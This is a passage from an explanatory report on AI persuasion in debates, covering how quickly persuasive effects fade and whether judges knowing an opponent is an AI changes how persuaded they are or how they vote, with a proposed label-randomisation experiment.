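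People outside a study may not spend 14 minutes reading an AI's arguments without being paid. This matters a lot for political campaigns but less for verdicts, because a judge has agreed to follow the whole debate. How quickly the effects faded also matters more for campaigns than for verdicts, because a judge decides straight after the debate, when the arguments have their full effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4.

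### Knowing that a debater is an AI

A judge who suspects that one debater is an AI may be more critical of it. She might give it no credit for fluent writing, which is easy for an LLM, or assume that it invented some of its facts. Or she might trust it more. Slonim believes that audiences considered Project Debater's data reliable because they knew it came from a machine.

Participants in Salvi and colleagues' debates recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three times out of four. Those who thought they were debating an AI had 37% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate (95% interval 3% to 83%). They may have found it easier to give way to a machine than to a person, or they may have decided that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were so good. GPT-4 with personal data kept most of its advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether participants thought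 their opponent was an AI.

An experiment can determine the direction of causation by randomly labelling some messages as AI-generated. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study that did this and found that the label did not make the messages less persuasive. In their own experiments, they did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI.

These results concern opinions, and a judge could be persuaded by an AI's arguments but still give the win to the human. She may feel that a person who answered well under pressure deserves more credit than a machine that wrote the same answer instantly. Researchers could test this by showing judges the same debate with the labels "human" and "AI" randomly assigned to the two sides and comparing the verdicts.
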